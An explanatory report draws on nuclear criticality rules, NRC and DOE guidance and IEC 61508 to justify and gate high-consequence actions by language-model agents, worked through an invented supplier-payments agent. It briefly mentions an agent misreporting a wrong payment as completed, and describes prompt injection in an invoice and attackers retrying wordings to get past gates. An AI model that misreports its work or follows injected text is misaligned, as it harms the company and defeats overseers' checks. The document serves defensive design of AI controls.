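# Controlling high-consequence actions by AI agents: redundant controls and worst-case analysis

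## Agent actions, consequence levels and two ways to justify a dangerous one

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, a program trained to produce text, chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, update records and pay bills. Most of these actions are harmless or easy to fix, but some are harmful and hard to fix, such as when an agent moves money out of an account, deletes a database or sends a private message to a stranger.

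Designers of nuclear and industrial plants have long had to justify running equipment that could do great harm. They can argue that several independent controls would all have to fail before anyone was harmed, or that the worst outcome would be tolerable even if the controls failed. Whether either argument applies to an AI agent depends on how the agent acts on the world and how much harm its actions can do.

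### From a proposed call to an effect

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes a repeating cycle. The model receives a view of the current situation, retrieves what it needs, plans, acts through a tool and observes the result. A tool is any function, such as a file edit or a bank transfer, that the surrounding software offers to the model. The review calls this software the harness.

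The model only writes text. To pay an invoice, it writes a structured request specifying the payment tool, payee, account number and amount. The harness reads the request, attaches the company's credentials and passes it to the payment service. Nothing outside the agent changes until this hand-over, which starts the payment. A gate is a check outside the agent that must allow the proposed action before the harness carries it out.

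Much of what a model produces doesn't need a gate. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risk of agent actions, formally separates these outputs from actions with side effects. An action has side effects if it changes some designated part of the outside world, compared with doing nothing, and the agent alone cannot freely and immediately reverse the change within agreed limits of time and cost. The outside world includes ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, legal commitments and security permissions. It excludes internal reasoning, such as considering whether to empty an account.

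Instructing the model never to pay an unknown supplier is a weaker control than the gate. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), such prompting makes violations less likely but does not stop one when it occurs, whereas taking a tool away from the agent rules the action out. Prompt injection makes instructions even less reliable. An attacker can hide text in an invoice stating that the supplier is already approved, and a model that accepts this claim when it proposes the payment will probably accept it again when asked to check its own work. A separate program that compares the account number with a list gives the same answer whatever else the invoice contains.

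*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, defines a deployment control as a mechanism outside the model's own judgment. Several recent designs apply the same separation. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) surveys systems that enforce rules at the tool call, including one in which neither the model nor its planner has authority to approve anything. In *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026), a mediator allows, blocks or rewrites each proposed action, for example by turning a payment into a request for a person's approval.

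A gate has to be outside the model to be sound, but that isn't enough. If the gate reads only the agent's summary of the invoice, the agent still controls the gate's input.

### What makes an action high-consequence

A consequence level is a class that a designer assigns to an action according to its worst credible harm. The level depends on how severe the harm is, how many people or systems it reaches, whether anyone can reverse it, and how quickly someone would notice. An action can be irreversible but trivial, such as deleting one scratch file, and an outage that hits every customer can do great harm even if it is fully reversible. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scoring scheme for companies' in-house agents, scores the scale of harm and the ability to undo it separately.

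Srivastava classes a consequence as high if it is severe or irreversible. Adding a control does not change this classification. This rule avoids circular reasoning, because if a gate lowered the consequence level of a payment, the gate might no longer be required at that level.

Reversibility needs the most care, because an "undo" button can promise more than it delivers. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

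- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever undoes the action already has the power to write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A mistaken bank transfer meets the first condition, since the ledger shows the old balance. It fails the other two, because the money is in someone else's account and the company needs that person or a bank to return it. A refund is compensation rather than restoration, and Waghmare and Sufi warn that having a refund function does not show that the consequences are bounded. Disclosure is even harder to undo, because deleting a message does not affect the people who have already read it. *Parallax* (2026), a design for agents that can roll back their own mistakes, has the same limit. Its rollback works on local files but may not work on sent emails or calls to outside services,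 so those actions depend more on checks before execution.

Speed of detection matters because the other properties change while an error goes unnoticed. A backup expires, or the recipient of a wrong payment spends the money. An article on agents on EngX, the online community of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, describes a typical bulk error in which the first few actions look fine and the problem shows only around the thousandth.

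### Why an error rate does not settle the matter

The EngX article gives the example of a system that succeeds 97% of the time. Whether the other 3% is acceptable depends on what happens when the system fails. A person can delete a bad email that an agent has drafted, but not one it has already sent. The errors may also cluster. In the article's terms, one wrong decision is noise, but the same wrong decision applied to 5,000 support tickets is an incident.

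Srivastava's formula for loss shows where the error rate fits:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity, given harm

The error rate is only the first factor in the formula. Controls mostly reduce the second, by catching a failure before it hurts anyone. The third depends on what the agent has the power to do. Srivastava treats two other paths to harm separately from the formula. Even with an error rate of zero, a system can do damage while behaving exactly as intended, and someone can misuse it.

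Even the full product can mislead, because it is an average. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 million has an expected loss of $50, the same as an action that wastes $50 every time. A small company can absorb a $50 loss but could be ruined by a $50 million one. Srivastava therefore asks for a separate figure, the stressed loss, which is the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible. The organization judges whether it could withstand that loss, without estimating its probability. Srivastava acknowledges that *R-BED* is a specification nobody has yet tested in practice, but the difference between an average loss and a ruinous one does not depend on that test.

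### Two routes to justifying the action

An owner can justify letting an agent take an action with a high consequence level in two ways. The first is to use redundant controls, each able to stop the harm alone, so that the harm occurs only if all of them fail. The double contingency principle in nuclear criticality safety is a rule of this kind. The second is bounded-consequence analysis, which argues that the harm stays below a stated, tolerable limit even if the controls under study fail. In the formula, redundant controls reduce the probability of harm after a failure, while bounded-consequence analysis sets an upper bound on severity and does not address the probabilities.

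Redundant controls add little protection unless they are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. For example, a traveller with an early flight might set two alarm clocks. If one has a worn spring and the other is sound, the worn spring does not make the sound clock more likely to fail, so the second alarm is a real safeguard.

Now suppose that both clocks run off the same wall socket and the power goes out overnight. This is a common-cause failure, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022) defines in its nuclear safety glossary as the failure of two or more components from a single event or cause. It lists design defects, maintenance errors and natural events among the possible causes. The usual remedy is diversity, which means building the redundant controls on different principles or buying them from different makers,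 so that one defect does not defeat them all. The traveller could pair the mains clock with a wind-up one. But different hardware does not help if the traveller misreads the ticket and sets both clocks for the wrong hour.

The IAEA glossary also warns that a failed backup may go unnoticed until someone tests it or needs it. An owner can therefore believe for months that two controls work when only one does.

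Bounded-consequence analysis rests on a different choice, between conservative and best-estimate assumptions. If the drive to the airport usually takes 40 minutes, a traveller who plans on 40 is using a best estimate, while one who allows 90 in case of roadworks is being conservative. Conservative analysis errs towards the worse outcome on each uncertainty. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide written by British nuclear operators, gives the example of a worker's radiation dose in an accident, for which the best estimate might be 15 millisieverts and the conservative figure 60.

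The guide also warns against making assumptions too conservative. Conservative assumptions multiply, so three inputs that are each ten times worse than the best estimate can give an answer a thousand times worse, and readers stop believing the analysis. An inflated bound can also direct effort to the wrong place or lead to extra maintenance that exposes workers to radiation.

### A worked case: the supplier payments agent

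An invented example shows what each route requires. A company's agent reads invoices and proposes 100,000 supplier payments a year, with a maximum of 400 a day and $10,000 per payment. One proposal in 1,000 is wrong because it names the wrong payee, states the wrong amount, or repeats a payment the company has already made. Each wrong proposal is a demand on the gates, meaning an occasion when a control is needed to prevent harm.

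On the redundant-controls route, the owner might choose two gates. A program compares the payee's account number with a register of approved suppliers, and a clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order. The owner must then show that either gate alone would stop a wrong payment. But the register check cannot catch an inflated invoice from a genuine supplier, so the company has only one gate against that kind of error. The owner therefore needs to check each kind of wrong payment separately.

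The owner must also look for shared causes of failure. If the clerk's screen takes its supplier details from the same register, a single bad entry can defeat both gates. Srivastava would treat the two gates as possibly correlated until a test with both degraded showed otherwise.

The next step is to measure the gate's failure rate. According to Srivastava, a gate must handle 2,995 test cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in 1,000, and even that assumes the cases are independent and resemble the real work. The clerk also needs testing, with planted errors and a normal workload, because a person who approves hundreds of payments a day may stop reading them.

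In bounded-consequence analysis, the owner instead assumes that the gates let everything through and works out how much the company could lose before someone noticed and stopped the agent. This calculation leaves out the one-in-1,000 error rate, because a conservative analysis cannot assume that the agent keeps failing at its usual rate after something has gone badly wrong. The possible loss depends on the cap on each payment, the daily cap, the time to detection and the amount the company could be sure of recovering.

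The caps have to keep working during the failure that the analysis assumes. A daily limit enforced by the bank probably would. A limit written into the same program as the register check might fail along with it, and then the bound on losses would no longer hold. The owner also has to set a tolerable loss before seeing the result of the analysis, and to count harms that payment caps don't limit, such as an agent sending a supplier's bank details to a stranger.

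Repetition, chaining and adversarial choice may break the analogy between agents and industrial plant. An emergency shutdown system can wait years for a demand, but the payment gates check proposals all day, and an agent that has misread one invoice format will misread it every time. Chaining allows a sequence of actions to do harm that no single step reveals. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". The payments agent could do this by updating a supplier's bank details on Monday and paying that supplier's genuine invoice on Tuesday. Adversarial choice differs most from the failures engineers usually consider, such as a worn valve, because an attacker who writes prompt injections can try different wordings until one passes both gates, and then use it again. Srivastava notes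 that the rate of such attempts changes in response to the controls, so a test result holds only for the version tested and the effort the testers put in.

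## How nuclear rules choose between independent controls and worst-case analysis

Nuclear regulators use both independent controls and worst-case analysis, and some of their rules state when one can replace the other. The clearest example comes from the rules on criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction in fissile material such as enriched uranium. Reactors produce this reaction deliberately, but in a factory that dissolves, dries or stores uranium it is an accident, and the radiation can kill workers nearby.

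### The double contingency principle

The American Nuclear Society (ANS) publishes ANSI/ANS-8.1, the US standard for handling fissile material outside reactors. In a reply to an inquiry about its standards, ANS (2026) quotes the double contingency principle, which recommends designing a process so that a criticality accident would require at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes. One such change might be a second batch of uranium in a vessel meant for one. Another might be water leaking into dry powder, since water slows neutrons and makes a chain reaction easier to sustain.

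The standard's broader, firm requirement is that operators determine, before starting or changing an operation, that the whole process will stay subcritical (unable to sustain a chain reaction) under normal and credible abnormal conditions. Double contingency is one of seven technical practices that help them do this, but they may do it in other ways.

US regulation is stricter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses uranium fuel plants under Part 70 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). Guidance for its staff, the NRC's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle* (2005), explains how three requirements fit together:

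- Under 10 CFR 70.61(b), a credible event with high consequences must be highly unlikely, or the plant must mitigate its effects. A criticality accident would usually qualify, because a worker could receive more than 100 rem (1 sievert), enough to cause radiation sickness.
- Under 10 CFR 70.61(d), every process must stay subcritical under normal and credible abnormal conditions, with an approved margin. The plant must rely mainly on preventing an accident.
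- Under 10 CFR 70.64(a)(9), the design of a new plant or process must follow the double contingency principle. Many older plants have made the same commitment in their licences.

Section 70.61(d) is the strictest of these requirements. A plant could satisfy 70.61(b) by keeping doses low if a chain reaction started, so the NRC wrote 70.61(d) to rule out that approach. An operator who prevents every chain reaction also prevents the deaths and injuries that 70.61(b) addresses.

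Double contingency satisfies 70.61(d) only if the plant formally designates the controls as ones it relies on for safety, keeps them reliable enough to make each change unlikely, and shows that the process stays subcritical, with a margin, after either change alone. The last condition requires some worst-case analysis even when a plant relies on redundant controls. The analyst assumes the most reactive credible conditions and calculates the multiplication factor, the ratio of neutrons in one generation of the reaction to those in the generation before. A chain reaction sustains itself when the factor reaches 1, so the result, including its uncertainties, must fall below an approved limit.

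The NRC guidance gives tests for whether changes are "unlikely," "independent" and "concurrent" under the principle. An unlikely change should happen rarely or never in the lifetime of the plant. If such a change does occur, the design generally has a deficiency that the plant should correct. Related actions by the same person, or with the same equipment, generally do not count as independent. Changes are concurrent if the effect of the first lasts until the second happens, even if that is months later. The plant should therefore find and fix a failure in much less time than usually passes between failures.

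The supplier payments agent makes about 100 wrong proposals a year, so under these tests a wrong proposal is a regular event and cannot count as one of the two contingencies. Both contingencies must be gate failures. If the register check silently stops working, it stays broken until someone notices, and the company needs to notice before the clerk misses a wrong payment.

Whether a design meets the principle depends on more than the number of controls. A thick steel vessel too narrow to sustain a chain reaction can meet the principle without other controls if it cannot credibly leak, corrode or bulge. The NRC rejects a transfer of uranium solution into a wider tank if the only safeguard is that two operators draw separate samples. It accepts the transfer if a laboratory also analyses the two samples by different methods, a supervisor holds the key to the pump, and a radiation detector automatically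 closes a valve if the concentration is too high.

Other rejected examples rely on optimistic assumptions. In one, an operator judges the concentration of a solution by its colour. In another, the plant assumes that a pump will break down before an unsafe amount of uranium collects in its oil, although nobody has seen a pump fail that way. An owner who expects an AI agent to crash before it does serious damage is making a similar assumption.

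The NRC also prefers controls on two different parameters, such as mass and shape, because two controls on the same parameter are hard to make fully independent. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the government's nuclear sites, was stricter in a standard it has since replaced. According to DOE's *Process Analysis* (2007), a process with a credible accident and only one controlled parameter does not meet the principle. For a payment, checking the account number twice controls only one parameter, and capping the amount as well controls a second.

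NRC engineer Tripp notes in *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements* that the agency has accepted a variety of arrangements as double contingency. These arrangements are still acceptable as double contingency, but some may be too weak to satisfy 10 CFR 70.61.

### Where shielding allows fewer controls

A companion standard, ANSI/ANS-8.10, covers operations in which shielding and confinement would protect people even if a criticality accident happened. For example, operators might process the material by remote control behind thick walls. According to ANS, past accidents under these conditions mainly disrupted production and cost money. If the owner can accept those consequences, the standard allows a higher likelihood of an accident.

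The relaxation applies to the controls that prevent the accident. The number of unlikely changes that must occur before an accident is possible can fall from two to one, and the analysis of the process can be less conservative. The relaxation does not apply to the shielding and confinement, which should keep the dose below 10 rem (100 millisieverts) anywhere outside the shielded area and below 0.5 rem (5 millisieverts) outside the wider restricted area.

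Even under the relaxed rule, designers should keep single-contingency operations to a minimum. If prevention relies mainly on people following procedures, a single inadvertent departure from a procedure must not be able to cause an accident. The relaxation ends as soon as anyone enters the shielded area, for example to do maintenance, because ANS-8.1 then applies in full.

The owner of a payments agent could reason in the same way. A daily limit that the bank enforces might justify fewer checks on each payment, but the owner would then need the strongest evidence that the limit works. A justification for lighter controls would also lapse if conditions changed. For example, an agent that works on a test copy of the accounts may need only light controls, but it needs full controls as soon as someone gives it credentials for the live accounts.

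ANS maintains that its two standards do not conflict, because management may define a "credible abnormal condition" less strictly where shielding protects people. The weakness in this approach is that ANS-8.1 does not define "credible" and leaves it to the judgement of the professionals involved. Part of the relaxation is therefore that a possible accident is no longer called credible. The NRC's 70.61(d) leaves less room for this, because it requires a plant to prevent the chain reaction even if doses would be low.

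### Contingencies that do not count

Inspectors found operators misapplying double contingency at the US gaseous diffusion plants, which enriched uranium. According to the NRC's *NMSS-0021*, operators counted "unlikely events" as one of the two contingencies without any specific control that made those events unlikely. At the Portsmouth plant, they counted the failure of a bank of evaporators as unlikely, although the bank had a history of failing.

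The NRC objected that few events are unlikely in themselves, apart from earthquakes, floods and other outside phenomena. Most are unlikely because of some feature of the plant. If nobody identifies that feature as important to safety, the system that tracks changes to safety equipment doesn't cover it, and nobody can be sure it will be there and working when needed. The standards body supported the NRC's reading. The NRC judged that the issue had low safety significance and appeared confined to these plants. In January 2001 it was preparing a letter to them on the proper use of unlikely events. It dropped the issue partly because new requirements in Part 70 would make plants analyse their controls more systematically.

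An agent's owner can easily make the same mistake. The owner may say the agent is unlikely to email the whole customer list to a stranger. That claim is poorly supported unless the owner can name the control that makes it unlikely, such as a limit on recipients, and show that someone maintains it.

DOE gives a related warning about administrative controls, which work only if people follow a procedure. Its *Review Guide for Criticality Safety Evaluations* (1999), now archived, was written for staff who review contractors' safety arguments. One page of the guide, *Helpful Rules of Thumb* (1999), states that the failure of a single administrative control generally does not count as a contingency. It lists signing off a checklist and having someone check it a second time among the controls that deserve extra scrutiny.

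Two administrative controls can together count as one contingency if both must fail at once. In DOE's example, an operator signs that the valves are in the right position, and a second person, who must be at least as qualified, checks them separately at a different time. DOE also reports that the board overseeing safety at its defence sites found that administrative controls often lacked the assurance of effectiveness and reliability that engineered safety equipment received.

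By these standards, the payments clerk is one administrative control, and the clerk's approval alone would not be a contingency. A second language model that reviews the first one's proposals resembles the second check on DOE's list. Its owner would have to show that it works separately from the first model and is at least as capable of judging the payment.

### Common-cause failure in digital safety systems

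Reactor safety systems must meet the single-failure criterion, which requires a system to work even if any one component fails. Designers have to plan for such failures because they are likely during the life of a plant. They usually install several similar sets of sensors and logic, called divisions, so that if one breaks, the others can still shut down the reactor.

These divisions give little protection against a defect they share. If they all run the same program, conditions that nobody tested could disable them all at once. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), now at Revision 9, guides NRC staff in reviewing an applicant's defences against such common-cause failures. Applicants need not follow the document, but they must justify departures from it.

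The review begins by ranking the system by safety significance. The system that shuts down the reactor ranks high because some conditions need an immediate response. A control room chiller is also safety equipment, but it needs a less rigorous assessment because staff can control the temperature in other ways and shut down the plant if necessary. Every high-ranking system needs a detailed assessment. A system of the lowest rank does not need one if it is not connected to a more important system and the applicant shows that its failure would not disable a safety function or create a condition that the plant could not reasonably mitigate.

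In a detailed assessment, the applicant can try to eliminate the common-cause failure from further consideration, for example by building diversity into the system. Each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function alone, and the parts may not share a resource, such as a power supply or a communications module, whose failure would defeat the function. They also may not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. Periodic checks must confirm that each part still works.

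Exhaustive testing is another way, if the design is simple enough. The tests must cover:

- every possible combination and sequence of inputs
- every path that the program's logic can take
- every transition between the system's modes of operation

The outputs must match results that the testers set in advance, and the tested system must accurately represent the one the plant will install. Systems below the highest rank can pass with a less rigorous argument based on their design features, the quality of their development and their operating record.

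If the failure remains possible, the applicant can use a diverse means to limit its effects. This may be an existing system, a new one or an operator acting by hand. It may perform a different function from the system that failed, as long as it keeps the plant within its safety limits. For manual action, the applicant has to show that operators can do the task reliably in the time available. Their controls should connect downstream of the equipment that could fail, so that defective software cannot block the command. A stop button that sends its signal through an AI agent's software would not have this protection.

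Section B.3.3 of the document allows the applicant to leave the failure possible if a bounded-consequence analysis shows that its consequences would be acceptable. If the failure coincides with a disturbance that operators expect during the plant's life, the radiation release must stay within 10% of the applicable dose guideline, and the reactor's cooling circuit must stay intact. If it coincides with one of the serious accidents in the plant's safety analysis, the release may reach the full guideline, but the cooling circuit and the containment around it must stay intact.

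The tolerable release is one-tenth as large for the more frequent kind of event. An agent's gates are used every day, so by the same logic the limit on the loss from an ordinary error would be low, and any higher limit would apply only to rare events.

Since 2023, NRC policy has also allowed a risk-informed route. The applicant adds the common-cause failure to the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the likelihoods and effects of many accident sequences. In the simplest version, the applicant assumes the failure is certain and calculates how much the total risk rises. If the failure adds less than one in a million to the yearly frequency of core damage, and less than one in ten million to that of a large early release of radiation, it is not risk significant, and standard design and verification are enough. Above those levels, the applicant needs stronger justification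 as the risk rises, and must provide a diverse means if other measures prove inadequate.

### Realistic assumptions, spurious operation and connected systems

The NRC permits best-estimate analysis of these failures because it treats them as beyond the design basis, the set of events that a plant must be able to withstand. The Commission took this position in 1993. Traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely a hidden software defect is to cause a failure, but engineers can calculate the failure's effects. In a best-estimate analysis, they may start from realistic temperatures, pressures and power levels, and they need not assume that a second, unrelated accident happens at the same time. An applicant may choose conservative assumptions instead.

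This reasoning does not carry over easily to an agent's gates. The NRC can accept realistic assumptions because it expects the failure to be very rare, but an attacker can use prompt injection to make a gate fail. Without evidence that such failures are rare, an owner has more reason to use conservative assumptions.

Common-cause failures can also make a system act when it should not, and the NRC requires the assessment to cover this spurious operation. The assessment treats it as the event that starts an accident and assumes that no other accident is already under way. Instruments on the affected equipment normally reveal it. Spurious operation can still be worse than a failure to act. For example, if one division of an emergency cooling system starts by mistake while the display shows that the whole system has started, operators may take longer to find the problem than if nothing had started.

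A wrong payment is a spurious operation of the payments agent. It may go unnoticed because the ledger records an ordinary transfer and the agent may report that it completed the task correctly. If a gate blocks a genuine payment, which is a different kind of failure, the supplier will probably complain.

Connections between systems make both kinds of failure harder to predict. The NRC's rule is to assess connected systems by the methods suited to the most safety-significant one. Its reviewers look especially at ordinary equipment linked to safety equipment, and at single platforms that control several functions. According to the document, a system can also be risk significant because of its functions' combined effects and hidden dependencies, even if no function is risk significant alone. Chains of agent actions pose a similar problem. Under the NRC's approach, a tool that edits supplier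 records would face the same scrutiny as the payments tool that relies on them.

### Which criteria a language-model agent could meet

A language-model agent could not pass the exhaustive test. Suppose a model recognizes 50,000 tokens, the word fragments in which it reads text, and an invoice contains 1,000 of them. The number of possible inputs is

50,000<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 10<sup>4,699</sup>

and this covers only one invoice, without the sequences of messages and tool results that an agent also reads. The match between the tested and the installed system is a further obstacle, because an owner who rents access to a model may not control when the supplier changes it.

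A simple gate is much easier to test completely. If account numbers have eight digits, a program that compares them with a fixed register has only 100 million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. Those tests are enough only if the program keeps no memory from one check to the next. Otherwise, they must also cover sequences of inputs.

Diversity between two language models is possible in principle, but the NRC's criteria are demanding. Two models may have learned from much of the same text, and their developers may use the same software tools, so different names and suppliers would not show that the models do not share a defect. The owner would need evidence that inputs that mislead one model do not also mislead the other.

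The more promising options do not require anyone to understand how the agent works inside. An owner can provide a diverse means of stopping the harm, or show that the consequences are acceptable if the agent and its model-based checks all fail. The NRC's risk calculation that treats the failure as certain also avoids estimating the agent's reliability, but it requires a detailed risk model of the whole plant, and few companies that use agents have anything comparable.

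### Choosing controls from the unmitigated consequence

DOE uses worst-case analysis at an earlier stage, to decide which controls a facility needs. DOE explains in an appendix that its nuclear safety rule requires the contractor running a facility to analyse the work and its hazards. The contractor then identifies the safe boundaries and hazard controls that protect workers, the public and the environment, and records the results in a documented safety analysis.

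Under DOE-STD-3009, the department's main standard for these analyses, the contractor estimates the unmitigated consequence of an accident, meaning what it would do if the controls did not work. As with Srivastava's consequence levels, adding a control does not lower the unmitigated consequence. The estimate uses conservative assumptions about, for example, how much material is present and how much of it escapes into the air. The contractor compares the resulting dose to a person at the site boundary with a guideline of 25 rem (250 millisieverts). If the dose exceeds the guideline, the facility needs controls of the highest grade, which DOE calls safety class. DOE uses the guideline to select controls and does not regard 25 rem as an acceptable dose to the public.

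DOE's 1999 review guide uses a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle material through built-in gloves, to show how worst-case analysis can determine whether safety depends on a control. If the contents stay subcritical even when liquid fills the whole box, safety does not depend on the drain. If more than two inches of solution on the floor of the box could go critical, a working drain is essential, and the safety evaluation must require regular inspections of it.

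The guide also warns against needless limits, which it calls "infraction traps". In its example, a ring-shaped tank stays subcritical until the space between its walls exceeds about three inches. If the safety document specifies 1.5 inches, plus or minus an eighth of an inch, a tank measuring 1.7 inches breaks the rule even though it is safe. Too many such limits swamp operators with trivial demands and hide the serious violations. Requiring approval for harmless agent actions could have the same effect on the people who review them.

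### Deliberate acts

Most of this safety analysis assumes that nobody is trying to cause the accident. The NRC's 2005 guidance allows an analyst to dismiss a long series of improbable human acts if nobody would have a "reason or motive" to commit them. Under the NRC's position on digital systems, reviewers check cybersecurity features only to make sure that they do not impair the safety system. These limits are reasonable for studying accidents, but an attacker has a motive and may carry out the sequence that the analyst dismissed.

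Nuclear security analysis starts with a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers that a facility's defences must be able to defeat. The NRC's version for nuclear power plants, in 10 CFR 73.1, includes well-trained armed attackers, vehicle bombs, help from an insider and cyber attacks. The operator must design against this threat without first estimating how likely an attack is.

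For an agent, a comparable description would state which documents an attacker can write, how many attempts the attacker gets and how much the attacker knows about the gates. This would give testers a defined attacker to test against, which an estimate of the agent's ordinary error rate could not do. The owner would have to revise the description as attackers improved.

The two-person rule guards against insiders by forbidding anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or certain other sensitive items. At least two authorized people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized act by the other. DOE's second check of the valves mainly guards against mistakes, whereas the two-person rule is also meant for cases where one of the pair may be disloyal. The rule fails if both conspire or if one stops paying attention.

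Prompt injection can make an agent act like a disloyal insider, using genuine credentials to follow someone else's instructions. A second approver helps only if the same attack cannot also compromise it. Two copies of one model that read the same invoice therefore do not fulfill the rule's purpose, while a clerk who phones the supplier on a number already on file comes much closer.

### What nuclear regulators have said about AI

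Nuclear regulators began to consider AI before language-model agents were common. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), concluded that the existing safety principles were sound but that their accompanying guidance needed interpretation for machine learning. It also noted that even extensive testing can miss defects between test cases.

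In September 2024, ONR, the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which sets out principles but is neither a requirement nor formal guidance. The paper sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. Uses that combine serious consequences with high autonomy are the most difficult, because people may not have time to verify an output before it takes effect. In these cases, either the AI must function properly or more robust systems must limit the damage when it does not.

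The regulators doubted that anyone could demonstrate proper functioning. They wrote that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They also considered most AI systems too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety. AI models have become far more capable since 2024, but that does not by itself provide a failure probability that a safety case could use.

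Without that certainty, the paper recommends considering whether the consequences of failure are tolerable or whether another independent, sufficiently reliable system can manage them. The older rules offer the same two options. The regulators suggest keeping the protective system as simple as possible and using conventional software to restrict the AI's inputs and outputs. If every output that the software allows is safe, safety can depend on the surrounding system instead of the AI.

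In one of their examples, an AI system that handles material in a glovebox might damage the containment, but the consequences could be accepted because that risk may be negligible compared with the benefit of sparing workers a radiation dose. At the other extreme, the consequences may be so severe that an applicant would find it very hard to justify using AI at all, particularly where conventional technology could not prevent them.

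A system can also affect safety when its own failures appear harmless. For example, an AI tool might recommend less maintenance on a plant's turbine, which then leads to more unnecessary turbine shutdowns. Each shutdown can trip the reactor and place another demand on its safety systems. An assessment of only the tool's direct effects would miss this.

The regulators are also cautious about relying on people to catch AI errors. Reactor operators can learn the logic of a conventional control circuit and notice when it misbehaves, but with many AI systems they can see little of how the system reaches an output. An operator who sees such a system perform well for months may stop monitoring it and so stop being an effective backup.

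## How industrial standards match controls to consequences

Outside the nuclear industry, engineers mostly use numerical reliability ratings for controls, with higher ratings required where the possible harm is worse. The main standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems of all kinds. IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both concern functional safety, the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. In a typical system, a sensor measures the pressure in a vessel, a logic unit checks whether it is too high, and a valve closes if it is.

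### Safety integrity levels and how often a control is needed

The standards assign each protective function, such as closing that valve, a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with SIL 4 the most reliable. *Concepts and Requirements*, a university summary of a chapter in Marvin Rausand's textbook *Reliability of Safety-Critical Systems*, lists the IEC 61508 bands for each level. The last column converts the hourly rates into years.

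| Level | Rare demands: probability of failure on demand | Frequent demands: dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup> | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
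| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10<sup>-8</sup> to 10<sup>-9</sup> | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

IEC 61508 treats demands on a control as rare if they occur no more than once a year. The control is then in low-demand mode, and the frequency of accidents is the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. A shutdown system that fails once in 100 demands and faces one demand every ten years allows an accident about once in 1,000 years.

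That calculation assumes each demand lasts only a moment. In an example from *Concepts and Requirements*, a fire pump has a 2% chance of not starting and a 1% chance of failing in each hour it runs. If a fire lasts three hours, the pump has about a 5% chance of failing to put it out. If a fire breaks out every 20 years, one will burn out of control about once every 400 years. Likewise, a freeze on a bank account would have to hold for as long as an attack lasted.

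Above one demand a year, the measure changes to dangerous failures per hour. When demands are frequent, a broken control will probably face another demand before anyone repairs it, so the number of accidents depends on how often the control breaks. In continuous mode, the extreme case, the control is always holding the hazard back, so harm follows almost as soon as it fails.

The supplier payments agent makes about 100 wrong proposals a year, or one every three to four days, so its gates operate in high-demand mode. If the register check breaks and lets everything through, monthly testing will leave the fault in place for about 15 days on average. About four wrong proposals will reach the broken check in that time.

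A gate can also work as designed and still misjudge a case. If demands were rare, a gate that misses 1% of wrong proposals would be on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. With 100 demands a year, it would let through one wrong payment a year, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>-4</sup> an hour, which is more than ten times the SIL 1 limit. To reach SIL 1, it would have to miss fewer than one wrong proposal in about 1,140. The owner would need about 3,400 test cases without a miss to show this with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic that gives Srivastava's figure of 2,995.

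The comparison is only an analogy, because the bands are meant for injuries and environmental damage, and a company can tolerate wrong payments more often than a refinery can tolerate explosions. But the same miss rate causes more harm when there are more demands, so an owner who sets a target for a gate also has to count the demands. A persistent attacker moves the gate closer to continuous mode, because the attacker is likely to find and use any weakness soon after it appears.

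### Minimum fault tolerance and design errors

Because failure data are uncertain, IEC 61508 sets a minimum hardware fault tolerance as well as a limit on the calculated failure rate. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous faults a part of the system can have and still do its job. Two valves in series have a tolerance of one if either can stop the flow. Three sensors also have a tolerance of one if any two can trigger a shutdown, and this arrangement prevents a single faulty sensor from shutting the plant down unnecessarily.

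The minimum fault tolerance depends on the SIL, the type of component and the share of its failures that either leave the plant safe or are detected by an automatic self-test. A component is type A if engineers know all the ways it can fail, can predict how it behaves when faulty, and have reliable failure data. Anything else is type B. *Concepts and Requirements* gives the example of a type B smart sensor for which that share is 85%. At SIL 2 the designer needs a fault tolerance of one, and so at least two sensors, whereas a single type A component with the same share would be enough. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 has a simpler table, in which SIL 2 requires no fault tolerance in low-demand mode but a tolerance of one when demands are frequent or continuous.

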